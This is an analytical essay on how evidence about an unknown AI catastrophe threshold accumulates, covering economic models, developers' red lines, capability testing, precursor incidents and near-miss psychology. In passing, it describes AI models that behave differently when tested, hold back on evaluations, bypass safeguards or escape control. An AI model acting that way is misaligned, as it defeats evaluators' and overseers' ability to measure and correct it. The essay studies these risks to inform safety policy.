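Suppose people have used a new AI system for six months without a catastrophe. Under the simplest threshold model, its level of capability would now be permanently safe. For AI, that conclusion also requires assuming that the danger depends on capability alone and that any catastrophe would have happened by now.

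The danger probably depends on how people use a model as well as on its capability. After a release, users connect the model to new tools, let it work with less supervision, run more copies and learn to get around its safeguards. Its test scores stay the same, but people are using it in ways they did not during the first six months.

A delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe matters even if crossing depends only on capability. Suppose that a developer releases a model every six months, that each has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold if no earlier one did, and that a catastrophe follows a crossing after two years on average. After six months without a catastrophe, the chance that the first model crossed the threshold has fallen only from 10% to 8%. After five models and two and a half years without a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them crossed it is 25%,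 because each release adds more to this chance than the following six months remove.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for side effects that appear only after enough time at a large enough scale. A short trial of a powerful model and a long trial of a weaker one could then both go well without revealing side effects that would appear in a long trial of the powerful model.

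### What planners learn in economic models of AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. Using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all of the growth and risk comes at once, and the survivors then enjoy the higher consumption for ever with no further danger from AI. The planner should keep using AI until

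v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States today, v is about 6.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should then continue until v reaches 10. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, v rises slowly, and she should run AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 33% risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead has an upper limit, as in Jones's case of γ = 2, v reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, she should not start in either case. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up".

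Jones models a constant hazard that ends when AI stops advancing. This is mathematically the same as a fixed threshold with an exponential prior, although Jones does not mention a threshold. Survival therefore does not change the planner's estimate of the next year's risk.

This changes if she doesn't know the hazard. Suppose δ is equally likely to be 0 or 4%. The average is 2%, the rate at which Jones's planner would refuse to start. But with logarithmic wellbeing, running AI for more than about 40 years is now better than never running it, and longer runs are better still, even though the risk of extinction approaches 50%. As with the earlier threshold that may not exist, a very distant benefit can justify going through the danger. With γ = 2, the benefit is limited, and she still refuses.

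In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms advancing AI technology and explicitly link the model to an unknown threshold. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so when both firms stop, the danger ends and the profits continue. Fudenberg and Koh explain that it is as if disaster strikes exactly when the leading firm crosses an unknown threshold, and that a constant hazard corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold. Their starkest example is a level beyond which AI might rapidly improve itself and cause human extinction.

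If its rival has stopped, a firm in this model should continue as long as another unit of technology would increase its profits by a proportion greater than the hazard rate. In the toy model, income x grows by a proportion 1/x per unit, so this is the same as the earlier rule, λ(x)·x < 1. Again, the rule doesn't depend on the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rate never falls as technology advances, which rules out the earlier heavy-tailed prior.

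*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that may or may not have harmful uses across many sectors of the economy. If it does, a disaster reveals them at some random date. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of harmful uses is 20%, and if they exist, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster the chance is 8%, and after 40 it is 3%. It falls in the same way as the legacy of a hidden crossing does while the planner stands still. But the rate of decline doesn't depend on how much the technology is used, because the planner learns only from time passing without a disaster.

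Society should nevertheless adopt the technology gradually, because some of the sectors that use it, half in the example, will be unable to give it up after a disaster. The sectors with the least potential for damage should adopt it first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster improvement also makes future output more valuable relative to present output, so society loses less from a short delay.

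In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that society discovers harm by using AI. In the paper's two-period model, each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The more widely people use a harmful AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second. If they can then stop using it, learning is a reason to adopt AI faster.

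Suppose b is 1, d is 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 33%. With learning, full adoption is worthwhile up to 49%, because being able to make a better decision later outweighs the expected loss now. The 49% cutoff follows from the model's payoffs; the draft's formula has a sign error and would give 90%. If nobody can reverse adoption, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt less at first than she would without learning, while one who is moderately pessimistic may adopt a little to find out whether it is harmful. If laboratory research can reveal the harm without anyone using AI, learning is never a reason to adopt faster.

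Learning adds value to each unit of early use. This value equals the chance that AI is harmful multiplied by the net damage, d − b, that people avoid in the second period. If harm in the first period destroyed society, there would be no later damage to avoid, and the added value would be zero. Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which society can survive and respond to.

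Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by waiting with learning by use. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) instead recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation. If AI has a fixed threshold and there is nothing else to learn, only a cap on how far AI advances in total reduces the risk. A speed limit helps when evidence or better safeguards arrive over time.

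| Model | What the planner can learn from | Does the danger end when AI stops advancing? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Survival alone, with a known hazard | Yes |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Survival alone, with a known hazard | Yes |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Survival alone, with a known hazard | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time without a disaster | Not while people keep using it |
| Gans | Use, or laboratory research | Not while people keep using it |
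| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both use and time | Not if the technology is harmful |

Jones's model and *Racing to Ruin* most closely resemble the aquifer case, and their planners have the least to learn. Society gets useful evidence about AI only in the models that replace the fixed threshold with a harm people can discover and respond to.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI and some other developers defend *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable models, watching how people use and misuse each one, and improving the safeguards before going further. Developers learn nothing about a fixed threshold just by taking small steps, so the argument depends on harm that society can recover from or on warnings that come before the catastrophe.

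Warnings can be very valuable. Suppose that in the toy model with a uniform prior from 0 to 10, a clear warning appears whenever the level is within one unit of the threshold. A developer who advances in tiny steps will notice the warning as soon as it appears and can work out almost exactly where the threshold is, which raises her expected income from 2.5 to nearly 5. If each new model is a jump of two units, the warning raises her expected income only from 2.4 to 3, because she may jump past both the warning and the threshold. Iterative deployment therefore needs steps that are small compared with the distance from the threshold at which warnings begin.

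The practice makes most sense for harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Gans gives the example of a new social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. A laboratory test would miss this, but a limited release might reveal it while the damage is still small. Releases can also improve safety research. Gan assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute and could come from, for example, studying deployed models. If developers would keep training stronger models anyway, withholding them from the public would mean that society later faces a larger jump in capability, with less experience of the models in between.

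For a loss of control or an engineered pandemic, however, the first clear signal could be the catastrophe itself. A model that cannot escape its developer's control will not escape even if it would do so given the chance, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about how a more capable successor would behave. Developers may also be unable to reverse a release. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it cannot recall every copy. Gradual release also does not reduce dangers that arise during training or internal use, because the developer has taken those risks before the release begins.

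A good record of catching fraud or misinformation early is a reason to keep using iterative deployment for similar harms. To rely on iterative deployment against a catastrophe, a developer would also need evidence that smaller failures of the same kind come first, and early enough for the developer to stop before the next model.

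## Capability red lines as stand-ins for the unknown threshold

Nobody knows where a catastrophe threshold lies, or whether there is one, so the largest AI developers have drawn *red lines* and promised to act on those instead. A red line is a level of capability, chosen in advance and tested for, at which a developer or government has said it will require safeguards or a halt. One of OpenAI's, for instance, concerns models that can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI chose that line and can move it, but nobody chooses where a catastrophe threshold lies. A model can therefore cross a red line without doing harm, or cause a catastrophe before reaching any of them.

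Most red lines concern a particular skill rather than capability in general. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and define each line as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. If they get this right, the threshold for that kind of catastrophe can't lie below the line. But they can't draw a line for a danger they haven't foreseen, and developers disagree about some of the dangers they have foreseen. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 and, according to Fortune (2025), planned to handle it through its terms of service. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for this unconvincing. Google has a line for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory.

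### What a test adds

In the economic models, the planner knows the current level but not the threshold. An AI developer may not know a new model's capability level either. In a dangerous-capability test, testers try to get the model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions, so that the developer learns its capability level before exposing the world to it.

This information can be valuable even though it doesn't reveal the threshold. In the toy model with a uniform prior from 0 to 10, suppose a developer at 3 is training a model that will land at 5 or 9 with equal chance. If she has to release it untested, her expected income is 2.43, which is less than the 3 she gets by staying where she is, so she should stay. If she can test it first, she will release it at 5 and shelve it at 9, which raises her expected income to 3.29.

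A test can also show that an AI model is safe in one respect without anyone taking the risk. If a certain kind of catastrophe requires a skill the model lacks, the model can't cause it. In the economic models, by contrast, the only way to learn that a level is safe is to reach it.

Neither benefit covers the risks of training itself, since testers need a model that is at least partly trained.

### What tests miss

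Tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a model that fails may have the skill too, because testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. *Elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is often incomplete. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it unlikely that this had hidden much. Some models also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

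*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a formal model of testing for dangerous capabilities. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and orders the tests by the severity that each can detect. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level of severity. The paper uses this model to calculate the bias in testers' estimates of how dangerous an AI model is, and the chance that testers notice when an AI model crosses a given line.

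Tests can reliably show that a model has crossed a red line without showing how far past it the model is. Suppose the red line is at severity 5, and testers have one test each for abilities at severities 5, 6 and 7. If a model has the ability being tested, the tests detect it 90%, 60% and 30% of the time respectively, because more dangerous abilities are harder to elicit. All three tests miss a model at severity 7 only 2.8% of the time, so testers almost always notice that it has crossed the line. But they recognise it as a 7 only 30% of the time, and when they do detect it, they place it at about 6 on average. They miss a model at exactly 5 10% of the time.

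The 2.8% figure holds only if the tests fail independently. If the testers lack a tool that the model needs for every task, or if the model holds back on all of them, three tests are hardly better than one.

### Where to put the line

Suppose there is a reliable index of capability, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 100 on it. If society tolerates a 5% risk of crossing the threshold, the highest acceptable level is 62, because 2 points are 5% of the 40-point range.

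The red line has to be lower than 62. If capability grows by 15 points a year and the developer tests every three months, it can rise by 3.75 points between tests. If elicitation also misses 3 points, a model that scores 55 is really at 58. The line should therefore be 3.75 + 3 = 6.75 points below 62, at about 55. It should be even lower if capability grows faster or the developer tests less often.

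| Growth per year | Time between tests | Margin | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1 month | 4.25 | 57.75 |
| 15 points | 3 months | 6.75 | 55.25 |
| 15 points | 6 months | 10.5 | 51.5 |
| 30 points | 3 months | 10.5 | 51.5 |
| 30 points | 6 months | 18 | 44 |

This assumes the developer can respond at once. If installing safeguards takes two months and capability keeps growing meanwhile, the red line in the second row drops by another 2.5 points.

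The developer also has to forecast growth correctly. Suppose it sets the line at 55.25 and growth then doubles without anyone noticing. After a model scores just under the line, the next test might not come until a model has reached 65.75, where the risk is 14% instead of 5%.

Anthropic faced a version of this trade-off in 2024. Its first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and it found that its teams were rushing through them instead of improving their methods. It changed the interval to six months, or sooner if effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold. In the illustration, the longer interval would reduce the margin by 3.75 points, and even perfect elicitation would restore only 3. If capability grew by less than 12 points a year, the change could produce a net gain in margin.

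The prior over where the threshold lies matters more than any of this. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 100, the highest acceptable level would fall from 62 to 52.5, a bigger change than the original margin.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit like the 5% a risk threshold, and distinguishes it from a capability threshold, such as 55, and from a threshold for training compute. A developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of each decision and comparing that estimate with the threshold, or indirectly, as here, by using it to set a capability threshold. The paper observed that AI companies had defined their limits in terms of capabilities and did not seem to use risk thresholds. The main company policies in late 2026 still don't name a tolerated probability of catastrophe. Without one, outsiders can't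 judge whether a capability threshold is low enough, though they can check whether a model has crossed it.

### How three developers draw their lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical capability level for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. How strict these requirements are depends largely on what OpenAI accepts as adequate. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the Critical level for cybersecurity as "extremely high" and the assurance required of safeguards against misuse as very unclear.

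Google's method is the closest to the illustration. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the safety buffer becomes too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It doesn't publish the size of the buffer. For capabilities that people could misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before an external release, so development and internal use can continue if it judges its security adequate.

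The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has separate lines for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for AI that greatly speeds up research. It sets no numerical margin below these lines. The first version, from 2023, called for a sixfold scaling buffer between a tested model and the line, but Anthropic dropped the buffer a year later because it could not confidently predict how far a model was from the line.

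The three companies' lines for AI research show how differently developers can treat one danger.

| Developer | Where the line lies | What the developer says it will do there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI | Improve security, log and monitor all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and submit to outside review |
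| Google (acceleration level 1) | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, because of AI | Tighten security, and make a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |

OpenAI's line for the pace of research is much higher than Anthropic's, but OpenAI attaches a halt to it. A sensible plan could include both a low line that triggers monitoring and a high line that triggers a halt, but each company has only one of these lines for the pace of research. OpenAI also has a High level that calls for better security, but it defines that level by how much AI helps individual researchers.

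Binding law does less than the companies' own policies to set a capability threshold. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act names a capability at which development has to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they set their thresholds and follow the framework. The EU AI Act uses a threshold based on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and then requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

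OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and says that some of its internal practices go beyond them. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the company's own compliance document contains nothing binding about internal use, a complaint listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would go further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with mandatory testing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

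### What developers did at the line

In 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, while the model was still upcoming, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the definition. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

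OpenAI used the line cautiously by announcing a possible crossing before it had confirmed one. The safeguards also required more computing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

But the line didn't keep such models off the market for long. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released a second model at the Critical level by late October. Eight weeks earlier, no OpenAI model had officially reached that level. OpenAI offered Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside developers, at half the price of its predecessor and with the protections it had built for Astra. The company recommended the model for processing invoices.

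Anthropic's lower line for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic already has safeguards for this line, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and promises to maintain or improve them. For this line, it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry, whatever its competitors do. For the higher line, on novel weapons, it plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use, but the industry-wide standard calls for security that could withstand well-resourced attackers.

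Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise before it reached the line for AI research. As GovAI recounts, the original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments. For models that cross the AI research line, Anthropic will now delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. That delay will last only as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Its reason is that if one developer stops alone, less careful rivals may set the pace.

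Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the line. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the announcement through documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" reach the line, and admitted that it had recognised some past accelerations only after they happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the line, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not claim that any current model had crossed the line, and a 9 November document about its newest model had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model hadn't.

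In August, Anthropic estimated that progress was less than twice as fast as the baseline. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

Developers can measure the pace of progress only after doing the work that produced it, so acting on a forecast is one way to build in a margin. But outsiders can't check the forecast. As Zinner notes, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing some of its predictions for future models, and the company hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

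Crossing this line did not oblige Anthropic to stop, but the company had begun some of the work that the policy calls for. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, one of the steps it had planned for this line. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company also chose to delay new models by six weeks, and that it will review the delay in January and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

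### Crossed lines and lost force

A red line may lose its force if developers keep crossing it without harm or moving it when it becomes inconvenient. According to Fortune, OpenAI once said it would release nothing above "medium risk". In 2025 the company decided it might release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. By late 2026 it was selling a model with Critical capabilities, although the two labels are not directly comparable because Critical now describes what a model could do before safeguards. After a few such episodes, employees and regulators could reasonably expect the next line to move as well.

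The usual reply is that a red line marks where safeguards are due, not where the catastrophe threshold lies. The illustration supports this, and it also shows that people can cross a well-placed line without learning much about the danger beyond it. The line is at 55 and the lowest threshold the prior allows is 60, so there is no risk between them and the developer should expect a harmless crossing. Even at 62 the risk is only 5%. Someone who began undecided between this prior and there being no threshold would, after reaching 62 safely, raise her probability of no threshold from 50% to just 51%.

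That answers people who take a harmless crossing as proof that the line was too low, but not those who doubt that anything will happen at the next line. OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's weapons safeguards suggest that lines can make developers spend money on protection. There is much weaker evidence that lines can make developers halt, and halting matters most if no safeguard turns out to be good enough.

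Raising a red line also needs a better reason than the absence of a catastrophe so far, such as new evidence about the danger, better tests or stronger safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and adapt would call for further evaluation rather than automatically require stricter safeguards. It argued that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require them. Critics could dispute that claim about the danger directly. By contrast, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because it concluded that stopping alone might not make the world safer, not because it concluded that the threshold was further away.

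Small revisions can add up even if each looks cautious. Suppose the developer in the illustration reaches 62 safely and allows itself another 5% risk, which lets it go to 63.9. If it renews the allowance each time, the tenth round will aim for 76, and the ten rounds together will carry a 40% chance of crossing the threshold. A tolerated risk limits the danger only if it applies to the whole advance instead of starting again with each model.

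News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that relied on perplexity alone could therefore make a model considerably more capable without appearing to get closer to the limit.

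## Precursor incidents as evidence of nearness

A *precursor incident* is an event short of catastrophe that shares part of the causal path to one. One of the pumper's wells might turn brackish before salt ruins the whole aquifer, or an AI model might bypass a safeguard that would also have to fail in a real loss of control. The simplest threshold models contain no such events, which is why small steps are worthless in them. If precursors occur more often near the threshold than far from it, a developer can learn something about the next step before taking it.

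### When a warning should change the decision

In the toy model with a uniform prior from 0 to 10, a developer at 3 should go on to 5. Suppose she has an alarm that sounds 60% of the time when the threshold is within one unit and 10% of the time when it is further away. The prior chance that the threshold lies in the next unit is 1 in 7. If the alarm sounds, that chance rises to 50%. Going on to 5 would then give her an expected income of 2.08, and any other level above 3 would also give her less than the 3 she gets by staying, so she should stay. If the alarm is silent, the chance falls to 7% and she should go on.

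An alarm that sounded 60% of the time everywhere would leave the chance at 1 in 7. An alarm can also carry some information without being a good enough reason to stop. If this one gave false alarms more than about 26% of the time, she should go on to 5 even after hearing it, assuming she expects no further alarms on the way.

The value of a warning also depends on how much precautions cost. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), an overview of early warnings for climate tipping points, notes that people should take an action that costs nothing and can only help, with or without a warning. Warnings matter when precautions are too expensive to take all the time, and they must come early enough for the precautions to work.

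### What small steps buy

In the earlier example of iterative deployment, the developer always noticed a warning if she stopped within one unit of the threshold. Suppose she now has only a 60% chance of noticing one each time she stops in that zone. She advances in equal steps and halts at the first warning she notices.

| Size of each step | Stops in the warning zone | Chance of a warning before crossing | Chance if she hears of a warning one step late |
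|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 or none, with equal odds | 30% | 0% |

With steps of 0.5, she always stops in the zone twice, and the chance of missing the warning both times is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. With steps of 2, she jumps over the zone half the time. The last column applies if the warning reaches her only after she has taken another step. Steps of 1 are then as useless as steps of 2, because she hears of the danger only after crossing the threshold.

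Small steps help less if she keeps missing warnings for the same reason. Suppose she has a 60% chance of owning the right monitoring equipment, and without it she sees no warnings however often she stops. Steps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 then all give her a 60% chance of seeing a warning.

More stops also mean more false alarms. Suppose that each stop outside the zone has a 10% chance of producing one, and that the threshold is well beyond 5. On the way from 0 to 4, a developer who takes steps of 0.5 has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 19% for steps of 2. If she gave up for good at the first alarm, steps of 0.5 would keep her from reaching 4 more often than not.

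After an alarm, a developer does better to pause and run a second, independent test. In the example of the developer at 3, the first alarm raised the chance of a threshold in the next unit to 50%. A second alarm would raise it to 86%, and a test with no alarm would lower it to 31%.

### Why incident counts mislead

People often treat a growing number of incidents as a sign that catastrophe is getting closer. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that she is near a threshold. Near it, incidents happen at random at an average rate of 2 a year, and far from it at 0.2 a year. In one year she records three. This multiplies the odds of being near by

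(2/0.2)³ · e^(−(2 − 0.2)) ≈ 165,

and raises the chance from 10% to 95%.

Now suppose that she ran five times as many AI agents that year, which made both rates five times higher. She should expect ten incidents a year near the threshold and one far from it. Three incidents are much more likely at the lower rate. The multiplier is 10³ · e^(−9), or 0.12, and the chance of being near falls to about 1%. She would need four incidents to raise that chance above where it started, and five to raise it above 50%.

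The same three incidents can support either conclusion, depending on *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. If she is undecided between the two levels of exposure, three incidents raise the chance to 25%. Better monitoring has the same effect as more exposure, because a developer who installs it will find more incidents even if nothing else has changed.

The calculation also treats the incidents as independent. If all three came from one software flaw, she should probably count them as one. A single incident at the original rates raises the chance to only 16%.

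### How the US nuclear regulator weighs precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied accident precursors for more than four decades. In 1978, an expert committee recommended that it study the precursors of reactor accidents more systematically. The NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

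The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts start with a computer model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, and calculate the chance that other failures would have followed and damaged the reactor core. If a fault left equipment unavailable but no emergency occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

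US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), an initial screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the remaining 24 events were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had described in an event report.

How dramatic an event looked was a poor guide to its risk of core damage. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Analysts calculated a 6-in-a-million chance of core damage, below that plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A failed fan controller at Catawba did count. The fan ventilated the room of an emergency generator, and the fault lasted 274 days.

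The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each carried more than 60 times as much risk as each of the others. The count therefore indicates very little about the danger without a calculation of each precursor's risk. Trends are also hard to see because there are so few precursors. Those involving emergency generator failures show no statistically significant trend over the decade, but the 16 in the last three years equal the highest three-year total in the programme's history.

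Some precursors are followed by an accident at the same plant. In April 1978, relief valves in a reactor unit at Three Mile Island failed to close properly after a shutdown. Eleven months later, a different valve stuck open during the accident in which that unit melted down. The NRC now lists the 1978 event as a significant precursor, but it had no programme for identifying precursors at the time and published its first major report on them only in 1982. Davis-Besse in Ohio, by contrast, had four significant precursors between 1980 and 2002 without a meltdown.

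Nuclear precursors measure how likely an incident was to lead to core damage, which is slightly different from nearness to a fixed threshold. A reactor runs at much the same power for decades, and the danger comes from equipment and people failing at random, as in the exogenous models. The NRC can calculate the probability of core damage because it knows which safeguards stand between the incident and core damage, and has a record of how often each one fails. AI developers have no comparable model of the path to a catastrophe.

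### Near misses that reassure people

Even a strong warning does little good if people take it as good news. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events in which only chance prevented a failure. In one study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

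In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures, and one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish between the risk people feel and the risk they calculate.

People can reasonably take some reassurance from surviving a hazard, since survival is evidence about how dangerous the hazard is. How much reassurance they should take depends on what prevented the harm. They learn that a safeguard works if it prevented the harm as intended, but they learn only that the hazard occurs if chance prevented it, such as a change in the wind.

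How people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. Both descriptions were true of the same events, so a developer's incident report can encourage complacency even if everything in it is true.

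### Statistical warnings of tipping points

Climate scientists and ecologists look for warnings in a system's ordinary fluctuations. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so their fluctuations become larger and last longer. Researchers can measure these changes before anything has gone wrong.

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) formally defines the task as using data up to today to forecast whether the system will tip within some period Δ. The predictor compares an indicator with an alarm level κ, which the user chooses to balance missed warnings against false alarms. At either extreme of κ, the predictor is useless because it always or never forecasts tipping.

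When tipping is rare, even a good predictor gives mostly false alarms. Suppose the system tips in 1% of periods, and the predictor raises an alarm in 90% of those periods and in 10% of the others. Then 11 of every 12 alarms will be false.

The best alarm level may also change over time. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) tests several indicators on a model that divides the ocean into boxes. If the user always knows the best alarm level, the saltiness of the northern box predicts tipping as well as a more elaborate indicator based on the shape of the system's dynamics. But a real user would have to fix the level in advance, which makes the saltiness indicator perform much worse and the elaborate one only slightly worse.

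A faster approach to a threshold leaves less time to respond to a warning. In a laboratory experiment with a heated device that can break into loud oscillations, *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) finds that the time between the warning and the onset of oscillations shrinks as the control voltage changes faster. The relationship is an inverse power law with nearly the same exponent for different alarm levels. Part of the effect is inevitable, because a faster approach takes less time to cover any distance. Still, the result supports the case for slowing down near a suspected threshold, since people need the same time to respond however fast they are approaching.

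These methods don't transfer easily to AI. They need a long series of measurements from a system whose behaviour researchers can describe with equations. AI developers have a short series of different models, and nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability fluctuates in a characteristic way before a catastrophe. AI developers also have to balance missed warnings against false alarms, but they don't yet have an indicator with a known error rate.

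### The anthropic shadow

A safe record can also mislead because of who survives to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that observers systematically underestimate the frequency of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Nobody is left to record these events on planets where they killed all observers, so surviving observers see an unusually quiet history.

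Suppose that an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in some period, and that intelligent life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Of 100 such planets, 50 have no eruption and five survive one. The other 45 have no observers left. An eruption therefore appears in the history of only 5 of the 55 surviving planets, or 9%, although its true chance was 50%. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), calls the size of such an error the *anthropic overconfidence parameter*. If P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the parameter is

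(1 − P + P·Q) / Q,

which is 5.5 in this example and grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

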